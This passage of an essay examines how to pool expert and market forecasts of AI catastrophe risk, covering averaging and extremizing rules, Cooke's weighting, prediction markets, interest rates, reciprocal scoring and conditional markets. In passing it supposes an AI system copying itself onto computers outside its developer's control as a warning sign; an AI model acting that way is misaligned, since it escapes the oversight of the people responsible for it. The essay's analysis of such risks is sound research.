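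### Five forecasts, four answers

Pooling also requires a rule for combining the forecasts. Suppose five experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 25%.

| Rule | Calculation | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the forecasts and divide by five | 7.7% |
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Convert each forecast to odds, multiply them, take the fifth root and convert back | 2.1% |
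| The same, extremized | Raise the pooled odds to the power 1.5 before converting back | 0.3% |

The choice of rule changes the answer about 25-fold, even though the experts' forecasts stay the same. A leader with a 1% threshold would take the precaution under the first three rules but not under the last.

The mean depends mostly on the highest forecasts. If the most worried expert said 99% instead of 25%, the mean would rise to 22.5%. This is reasonable when the experts hold rival theories and the leader thinks each is equally likely to be right. A one-in-five chance that the risk is 25% adds five percentage points to the leader's estimate, no matter how low the other forecasts are.

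The median would still be 3% if the most worried expert said 99%, or if the least worried said zero. This limits the effect of careless and dishonest answers, but it also limits the effect of a well-informed minority.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 25% is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.333. The five forecasts have odds of roughly 0.001, 0.004, 0.031, 0.111 and 0.333. The fifth root of their product is 0.0215, which converts to a probability of 2.1%. This rule treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 10%, which suits experts who weigh the same kind of evidence and make proportional errors. But it gives great influence to anyone who gives a tiny probability. If the least worried expert said one in a million, the pool would fall to 0.5%, below the leader's threshold, and Jensen Huang's "0% chance" would make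 it zero whatever the others said.

### How far to push an average

Tetlock's team extremized its average by pushing it further from 50%, but the push should be away from the forecasters' starting point, which is not always 50%. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives a simple example. A coin lands heads some unknown fraction of the time, and every fraction is equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, and both see heads. After one flip, each should estimate the fraction at two thirds. Together they have seen two heads, which justifies an estimate of three quarters, further from the starting point of one half than either forecast.

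Raising the odds to a power, as in the table, pushes a forecast away from 50%. That is right for the coin but could be badly wrong for a rare disaster. Suppose all five experts started from a risk of 0.1% and raised or kept it after studying AI. Their pooled odds are about 21 times the starting odds, which gives a forecast of about 2%. Raising the pooled odds to the power 1.5 lowers the forecast to 0.3%. Raising the ratio of 21 to that power instead turns it into roughly 100, and the forecast rises to 9%. The same forecasts and exponent can therefore produce a much higher or lower risk depending on the assumed starting point, which is itself in dispute for an AI catastrophe.

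How far to extremize the average should depend on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. According to *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015), the average of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot. If the overlap is large enough, it may even be right to move the average back towards the starting point, according to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017). AI researchers who read the same papers are closer to the team that works together. Forecasters often choose the extremizing exponent because it worked on earlier questions, which *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) criticises as ad hoc. Results on those questions can't show which exponent suits an event that has never happened.

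### Weighting people by their record

The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds always fall between the lowest and highest forecasts. If everyone in the group gives a forecast between 0.2% and 0.6%, none of these rules can produce 3%. Correcting a bias that most of the group shares requires information besides the forecasts.

As *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains, Cooke's method, also known as the Classical Model, starts with calibration questions, which are closely related to the subject and whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts answer each question with a range instead of a single figure. The organisers score how well each expert's ranges match the facts, and they reward informative ranges over very wide ones. They then use the scores to weight the experts' answers to the questions that nobody can yet settle.

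In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting them by performance gave more accurate and more informative results than weighting them equally. According to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization project on the sources of foodborne disease used the method partly to reduce the effect of individual biases, such as overconfidence or a habit of overestimating bad outcomes.

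Contests between AI forecasters also show the value of selecting for skill. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI systems with ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus. A team of the ten best systems finished only 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A team of all 274 systems finished 12.08 points behind. Skill can also be limited to one subject. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested AI models and found that separate weights for each subject helped most when a model was reliable on some subjects but not others.

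Cooke's method can reduce a shared bias only if some members are less biased than the rest and the calibration questions identify them. If the whole group has the same bias, changing the weights only moves the pooled answer within the narrow range of the members' estimates.

The organisers could then correct the pooled forecast itself. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has found that its experts are too pessimistic. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives both the experts' median forecasts and a version adjusted for that pessimism. This can fix an error that every member makes, but only if there are enough settled questions to measure the error and the new forecasts contain the same error. There are no settled questions for measuring the error in forecasts of extinction risk.

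### Asking what other people will say

Another family of rules needs no past outcomes. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes the "surprisingly popular" rule. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg but expect many others to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict a high share of yes votes. Suppose they predict 75% on average and the actual share is 60%. Yes has a majority, but a smaller one than predicted, so the rule selects no, which is correct.

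Across 490 questions on subjects from state capitals to skin lesions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. In another test, professionals judged whether works of art were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 piece, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that most art is cheap, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge again for every voter. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about a quarter of the professionals voted for it.

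Forecasters thinking about an AI catastrophe also share the general knowledge that most predictions of doom have been wrong. If only a minority have further evidence, an average of everyone's forecasts may count the shared knowledge many times and the further evidence only a few times.

In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) studies related rules for numerical estimates. Suppose the information everyone has suggests a risk of 0.4%, while all the evidence together would suggest 3%. Half of a large panel have private evidence, and each of them gives it 40% of the weight in their forecast. The informed half then average 1.44% and the others say 0.4%, so the panel's average is 0.92%, just below the leader's threshold.

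The organisers also ask everyone to predict the panel's average. The uninformed half predict 0.4%. The informed half expect many colleagues to lack their evidence, and in Rilling's model they predict about 0.61%, which makes the average prediction 0.50%. The forecasts are higher than the panel expected, which suggests that some members know something the others don't. The minimal pivot adds the difference between the average forecast and the average prediction:

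0.92% + (0.92% − 0.50%) = 1.34%.

Rilling's neutral pivot adds the difference twice and gives about 1.75%. Both answers are above the leader's threshold. To reach 3%, the organisers would have to add the difference five times, but they could work that out only if they knew how many people had private evidence and how strong it was. In Rilling's model, a cautious organiser can add the difference at most twice without risking a worse expected error than the simple average.

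The neutral pivot beat the simple average in all twelve sets of experimental data, on subjects such as calories and grocery prices, though the difference was not statistically significant in two. It also beat several other corrections in eight of the twelve sets. The surprising overshoot method, one of these corrections, chooses a forecast from higher or lower in the group's range depending on how many people overestimated the average.

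All of these rules rely on a minority who hold the right evidence and know that others lack it. If nobody has the evidence, people predict one another's answers correctly and the pivot changes nothing. The rules could also go wrong in a company where people hide their fears, because employees might underestimate how worried their colleagues are. The pivot would then raise the pooled forecast even though nobody had private evidence. Researchers could detect such failures in the experiments because they knew the right answers, but a company asking about extinction would have no known answer to compare with.

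| Rule | Can it correct a shared bias? | Extra information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, median or geometric mean of odds | No | None |
| Extremizing | Only excessive caution in the average | The starting point, and how much the evidence overlaps |
| Cooke's method | Partly, if some members are less biased | Answers to related calibration questions |
| Adjusting for a known bias | Yes, if the bias stays the same | Many past forecasts with known outcomes |
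| Surprisingly popular rule and pivots | Partly, if a minority know better | Each member's prediction of the others' answers |

### Forecasts about AI that have come due

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament pooled forecasts from specialists and superforecasters, which its organisers could later check against events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

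Pooled (median) forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than those of individual participants, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the medians did not beat a simple algorithm that extended existing trends, and individuals did not even beat one that assumed nothing would change.

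Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the progress that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
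| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast of 9.7% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.82, which is worse than the 0.25 that somebody who knew nothing would have scored by saying 50%. Averaging the superforecasters' answers would have preserved the error, because they were mostly wrong in the same direction. The four errors were related, though. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so anyone who missed it was likely to get every question wrong.

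The groups overestimated progress in some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that an earlier group of AI forecasters had underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power and the number of publications. Raising every AI forecast by the same proportion would therefore have made some of them worse.

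More recent forecasters did better at predicting AI test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered an online survey around the start of 2025. Most had worked on or studied AI, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

| Measure for 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
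|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional hacking problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
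| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group was almost exactly right about two of the tests and too optimistic about a third, so it showed no general tendency to underestimate progress in AI research. Its largest errors were about money and public opinion, for which it had less data. The comparison with 2022 suggests that the shared bias depended on who was in the pool and when they made their forecasts, but the two surveys used different questions, and the later one covered only about a year.

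Some forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which supplied the risk estimates in the second section, can now be checked against results too. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the post that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, but earlier models had together already solved three different problems, so the percentages overstate the advance.

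The panel also expected too slow a rise in the length of tasks AI can handle. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

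These early results exaggerate the panel's bias. If a forecaster expects AI to reach some level in 2030, we can find out before then that the forecast was too late, but not that it was too early. The questions on which AI is behind schedule are therefore still open. The 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey asked about test scores on fixed dates, so they are better evidence of how large the errors were.

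Even when a forecasting question looks settled, the result may be misleading. In a survey published in February 2026, the panel estimated when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems statistically level with skilled humans on that test. The forecasts could still prove right, because they were about when AI would win, not when it would draw level. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the superforecasters expected an early AI win to mean little. The human baseline dates from 2024, many questions concern data-rich subjects such as weather and finance, and with so many AI systems competing, one might pass by luck.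 Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the objections are reasonable.

### What underestimating progress implies about danger

A person who expects slow progress has less reason to fear AI soon, so correcting their view of progress should usually raise their risk estimate. Based on the median expert's estimates for 2100 from the second section, someone who raises the chance of rapid progress from 10% to 50% because of the record should raise their overall risk estimate from 2.8% to 6%.

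The correction would be smaller in absolute terms for the superforecasters of 2022. Their median estimate of extinction risk rose only from 0.38% to 1% when they assumed human-level AI by 2070, so most of their disagreement with someone who says 25% is about what such a system would do and how well people would control it. Scores on mathematics tests provide little evidence about either.

The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy in the tournament and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and many were about unlikely events that predictably didn't happen. A participant could score well mainly by expecting little to change. It would be more relevant to compare participants who foresaw the AI results with those who didn't, though this would still test their understanding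 of AI progress more than of its dangers.

The 2025 survey included questions more directly about dangerous abilities. Its median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI did. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to somebody with only basic training. The survey's forecast for Cybench also underestimated models' hacking skill. Underestimating these abilities is a better reason to raise a risk estimate than underestimating progress in mathematics. But the weapons rating depends on OpenAI's own judgement, and a model that could help an attacker does harm only if the attacker can get past its safeguards and carry out the plan.

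People can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to be worse. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the expert panel raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 from slightly below that of electricity to almost equal to it. In the later survey, 70% of them still expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

The tournament's next questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If it happens, the superforecasters will have been badly wrong about the development on which many risk estimates depend, but project leaders would learn this only after someone had built the system.

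## Can markets and scoring rules handle a catastrophe?

Averaging forecasts preserves any bias the forecasters share, whereas in a prediction market anyone who spots the bias can profit by betting against it. But traders will make that bet only if they expect to collect their winnings while money is still useful, and after an AI catastrophe there may be nobody left to pay them.

### How trades become a probability

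A prediction market might sell a contract that pays $1 if an AI-enabled cyberattack causes $100 billion of damage before 2028, and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% expects the contract to pay 30 cents on average, so they expect to profit by buying it for less or selling it for more. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until the people who still disagree have bet as much as they want. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight describes the result as odds in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. If bettors end up staking $4 that carbon emissions will rise for every $1 that they will fall, the odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

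Kalshi and Polymarket run markets like this for real money, and Manifold runs them for play money. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and scores them, without any trading.

A contract's price matches the probability of an event only if a dollar is worth as much to traders when the event happens as when it doesn't. This condition can fail even when everyone survives. Traders who expect to be poorer after a disaster may value a dollar 50% more in that case, and will pay extra for a contract that works like insurance. A contract that pays $1 if a disaster happens would then sell for about 14 cents when the risk is 10%, and a project leader who read the price as a probability would overestimate the danger.

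### Nobody collects on extinction

With extinction, the error is in the other direction and much larger. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner either way, because it pays only when nobody is alive to collect. A trader who puts the risk at 10% will therefore pay no more for it than a trader who puts it at zero. The first trader might hope to resell it at a higher price, but the next buyer would have the same problem.

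The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives, is no more informative. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that when two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on the situations in which investors still value money. A safe government bond and the survival contract pay the same amount in all of those situations, so they should cost the same whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 50%. Anyone who compared the two prices would conclude that traders saw no risk.

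Scoring rules have the same flaw. A forecaster who believes the risk of extinction is 10% will get a better Brier score by entering 0%, because nobody will be alive to see the score if extinction happens. Not all Metaculus users have exploited this. Hadshar lists their forecasts as a 1.9% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 3.99% chance that an AI failure would kill more than a tenth of humanity. The users who gave extinction a chance above 0% presumably wanted to be truthful, since the scoring rule didn't reward them for it.

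### Long waits, small probabilities and thin markets

Survivors could collect on a bet that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, but they might have to wait a long time. At 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar in 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents today. If a contract that pays $1 for such a catastrophe this century sells for 3 cents, a trader who is sure there won't be one must put up 97 cents now to bet against it and receive $1 in 2100. The same 97 cents in bonds would grow to more than $17, so the trader has no financial incentive to correct the price.

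Waiting for a payout matters even over one year. At 4% interest, 97 cents grows to almost $1.01, which is more than the $1 the bet would pay. A few eager buyers could therefore hold the price at 3 cents even if every other trader thought the event impossible. An exchange can solve this by paying interest on the money traders put up, but it would still have to cover its costs.

Trading fees leave small pricing errors uncorrected. If the fee is one cent per $1 contract, nobody can profit by moving a price of 0.6 cents to the correct 1.1 cents. An error of half a percentage point hardly matters in an election market, but in a catastrophe market it would lead someone who relies on the price and has a risk threshold of 1% to think the risk is below that threshold when it is above.

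Thin trading also weakens the incentive to do research. If other traders offer only 10,000 contracts at 2 cents, someone who knows that the true risk is 3% can buy them all for $200 and expect to make $100. That would not pay for a week spent studying AI safety. Such a market is also cheap to distort. A company that wanted the price to look low could sell 10,000 contracts at 2 cents by putting up $9,800, which it would lose only if the disaster happened. Traders who pushed the price back up could again expect to make only about $100.

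### Contracts on warning signs

Traders can avoid the long wait by betting on events that might come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system copying itself onto computers outside its developer's control. These contracts pay out within a few years, while the winners can still spend the money. But such events may not reliably predict a catastrophe. Karger and colleagues, who proposed clusters of early-warning questions, describe good near-term proxies for existential risk as elusive.

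Two leaders can agree on the chance of a warning sign and still make different decisions, because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is if the sign appears. Suppose a market puts the chance of the sign at 20%, and one leader thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it appears and 0.5% if it doesn't. The total risk is then 1.4%. A second leader accepts the same price but thinks the risk if the sign appears is only 2%, which makes the total 0.8%. If both would take a precaution only when the total risk exceeds 1%, the first takes it and the second declines. The market can't show which of them is right, because its traders bet only on whether the sign appears.

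A single question can also be misleading. Andrews and Farboodi sorted AI model releases by whether Metaculus users then expected general AI, under one particular definition, to arrive earlier or later than before. After some releases the expected date moved later, which looked like bad news for AI progress. But judged by other questions, such as whether AI would reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the same releases seem to have been good news on average.

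### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), the world counts as ended only if no biological humans remain on the Earth's surface.

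This solves the payment problem, because each side receives money in a world where they can use it. But it also turns the bet into a loan, as the economist Scott Sumner pointed out in a comment. Let r be the yearly interest rate, after inflation, at which Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow, and p his probability that he will never have to repay. Over 13 years, the bet is better for him than an ordinary loan if

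(1 − p) × 200 < 100 × (1 + r)^13.

If the real interest rate r is zero, he gains when p is above 50%. If r is 2%, he gains when p is above 35%, and if r is 5.5%, he gains whatever he believes. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

A moderate believer's bet would be even harder to interpret. At 2% interest, a fair repayment on an ordinary 13-year loan of $100 is $129. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% should be willing to promise $144, because there is a 10% chance that they won't have to pay. Only the extra $15 or so reflects their belief about extinction, and a lender might ask for that much just because the borrower could forget, go bankrupt or refuse to pay. The lender could demand collateral, but then the pessimist would have to lock up money that they wanted to spend before the catastrophe.

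Yudkowsky's explanation makes the bet even weaker evidence. He asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival because he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the probability.

Nobody else offered Caplan the same bet for nine years. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that Greg Colburn has accepted $250 and will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030. With less than four years to go, these terms are much worse for the pessimist than those of the earlier bet. If Colburn could otherwise borrow at 2%, the bet is worth taking only if he puts the risk above about 46%. Caplan adds that he has never met a believer in AI doom who was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. That is a fair challenge to people who are nearly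 certain of doom, but someone who puts the risk at 10% expects to repay the debt.

### What interest rates reveal

If many people expected the world to end soon, they would save less and borrow more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this would push up interest rates, so the bond market might already contain a forecast. They start from a standard formula,

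r = ρ + σ × g,

where r is the interest rate after inflation and g is the growth rate of the economy. The term ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't be alive to see it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending to lean years followed by rich ones. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be extremely rich.

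In an example from an earlier post by Chow and colleagues, ρ is 1% and σ is 1. Growth of 2% then gives an interest rate of 3%, and the 30% growth that some people expect from advanced AI gives 31%. A 1% annual chance of extinction would add about one percentage point to the rate. The actual rate on 30-year US bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were making an enormous mistake.

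The argument is much stronger against explosive growth than against a moderate risk of extinction. No plausible error in the formula could hide a rise to 31%. But the example predicts a rate 1.4 percentage points higher than the actual one even with ordinary growth and no extinction risk. An error that large could easily hide an annual extinction risk of 1%, which would add up to more than 50% by 2100.

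Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates, so they rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but the people studied were responding to a diagnosis or a treatment rather than a disputed forecast.

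Even if the formula is right, a well-informed minority may not be able to move interest rates. An investor who is convinced that a catastrophe is near can bet that rates will rise, but profits only if other people become convinced while there is still time to spend the money. Otherwise the investor's best plan is to save less, and one person's spending has no visible effect on world markets. Long-term rates may therefore reflect the beliefs of ordinary savers, including any bias they share.

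Recent evidence does not fit the simple theory well. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around each of 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases that brought forward the Metaculus forecast date for general AI. If investors had seen faster progress as a sign of explosive growth or extinction, rates should have risen.

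In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or cut the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. If the cuts were permanent, 30 releases would have reduced that probability by almost three points, so investors would have needed to expect at least a 3% chance every year at the start. That seems too high for a drop in this probability to be the whole explanation.

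Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other reasons interest rates could fall. AI may shift wealth to people who own shares and leave the buyers of safe bonds worse off, or it may enrich people who save most of what they earn. It may also improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. All three could lower interest rates while investors expected faster growth. The study is good evidence that investors react to AI news, but a leader cannot tell from it whether those investors became more or less afraid.

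### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring does not depend on whether the event happens. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. Forecasters who expect the other team to work hard and answer honestly should therefore submit their own best guess at the truth.

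The weakness is that people can also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each does best to match whatever the other two say. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same figure, they have to do it too to win the prize.

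To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for matching the actual outcomes, a second for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both did better than the third. On a measure that also counted people's stated uncertainty, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

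The experiment shows that rewarding people for agreeing with skilled forecasters can make them try harder. Matching the superforecasters was a good way to approach the truth in this case because they were more accurate than the other participants, but the experiment doesn't show that they would be right about extinction.

If a panel shares a bias, the rule rewards forecasters for adopting it. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 3% but expects the other team's median to be 0.4%. In the model used by Karger and colleagues, the forecaster cares about both being right and winning the prize for matching, and so reports a compromise. If the two matter equally, the forecaster reports 1.7%. If the prize matters four times as much, the report falls to 0.92%, below the leader's threshold. A larger prize can increase effort, but it also increases conformity.

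Karger and colleagues recognise that a forecaster might suppress private information, such as an article in a language few others read, and they suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams don't correct a shared assumption, however, because all 50 people can read the same evidence and dismiss it for the same reason.

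The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, asking people to give their own forecasts and predict other people's. Hadshar reports that the people who best predicted others' forecasts were also the least worried. Among superforecasters, the top fifth gave a median 0.088% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the whole group. Among AI experts the figures were 0.24% and 3%, though the top fifth was only five people.

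The superforecasters' higher scores are a reason to lower one's estimate if skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting events. But they scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another.

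### A forecast about votes

Answers to questions about other people's views are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average member of its expert panel saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality. After readers objected in November 2025, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

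The two numbers can differ even for a perfectly consistent person. Someone might see a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expect 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Their best forecast of the vote is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.

Another person could answer 26% because they are sure the panel will be split. The institute had a sensible reason for its wording, since it can count votes in 2030 but may not be able to prove which scenario came true. However, at least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, so some answers were probably about progress and others about votes. The mistake affected one of the 18 questions, and the catastrophe estimates in the panel's later survey do not depend on it. The institute could have asked about progress and votes separately, then scored the vote forecasts and reported the answers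 about progress as beliefs.

### When a delay is bad news

A leader wants to know how large the risk is and how much a precaution would help. A company could try to estimate the benefit of a precaution with Hanson's conditional markets, which refund bets when their condition isn't met. Traders could buy one $1 contract on serious harm if the company delays a model, and another on serious harm if it releases the model on time. The difference between the two prices would reflect both the effect of the delay and whatever the decision reveals about the model.

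In this example, a delay always halves the risk. The company sees private test results before it decides. Traders know all the figures in the table but not which kind of model they are betting on.

| | Dangerous model | Safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all models | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the company delays it | 90% | 10% |
| Risk of harm after a delay | 10% | 0.5% |
| Risk of harm without a delay | 20% | 1% |

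The company delays 26% of its models, and 69% of those are dangerous, so a trader who hears of a delay expects harm with a probability of about 7.1%. Only 2.7% of the models released on time are dangerous, and their risk is about 1.5%. The contracts will therefore trade at roughly 7 cents with a delay and 1.5 cents without one. A leader who took these prices at face value would conclude that delays make models almost five times as dangerous and stop delaying them. But delays reduce the risk, which would be 4.8% if the company delayed no models and 2.4% if it delayed all of them.

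The traders have made no mistake, and better forecasters would produce the same prices. Dynomight explains in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a conditional probability describes what to expect when you observe a decision, which may differ from what happens if you make it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had already raised this objection with an imaginary presidential election in which a society that follows the prices makes the wrong choice. In an example from Karger and colleagues, forecasters might expect more deaths in a year with a mask mandate even if they are sure that masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is severe.

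### Deciding some cases at random

Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, points out that random decisions solve the problem. The company could promise to let a lottery decide one case in twenty, and the exchange would refund all bets on the other nineteen. A delay chosen by lottery gives traders no information about the model, so the prices in the example would become 2.4 cents with a delay and 4.8 cents without, and the difference would be the delay's true effect.

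But traders would then have little reason to do research, because their bets would have only a small chance of counting. Running many such markets at once would help if the exchange let people use the same money in all of them. The more serious problem is that the company would have to follow the lottery's result, and no one should release a model that has just failed its safety tests because of a random draw.

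A safer lottery would only delay models that the company was otherwise going to release. In the example, it would correctly show that a delay lowers the risk for those models from 1.5% to about 0.8%. It would not show how a delay affects the models that most worry the company.

Companies could also show traders the test results before trading begins, so that they learn nothing new from the decision. That would make the prices more useful without a lottery, but a developer may have good reasons not to publish exactly how its model can attack a computer network.

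Karger and colleagues avoid the problem by asking forecasters what would happen if a government adopted a policy immediately, with everything else the same, and comparing the answer with a forecast that doesn't assume the policy. Forecasters can then ignore the reasons a government might have for acting. In 2020 two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters used this approach to estimate how 11 policies, and two combinations of policies, would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues think stand up well in hindsight. But no exchange could settle bets on policies that governments never adopted, so the teams needed reciprocal scoring, which puts pressure on forecasters to conform.

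People have more reason to manipulate a conditional market when someone has committed to acting on its prices. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines markets used to decide on proposals according to their expected effect on the value of a digital token. It describes ways a proposer can raise a proposal's market price without improving the proposal, and concludes that the defences still need human reviewers.

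An AI developer that wanted to avoid a delay could use a similar trick. Suppose a regulator has promised to choose whichever option has the lower price for harm, and that without manipulation the prices would be 2.4 cents with a delay and 4.8 cents without one. The developer buys contracts on harm after a delay until they cost 6 cents. If nobody pushes the price back below 4.8 cents, the regulator allows the release and the exchange refunds the developer's bets, so the manipulation costs almost nothing. An occasional random delay would make the manipulation riskier, because the developer would sometimes have to keep contracts it had bought for more than twice their value.

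## Do experts move when they see other people's forecasts?

A pool or a market can correct a project leader's risk estimate only if the leader gives its number some weight. Psychologists measure this by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and asking again. The weight a person gives the advice is

(second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

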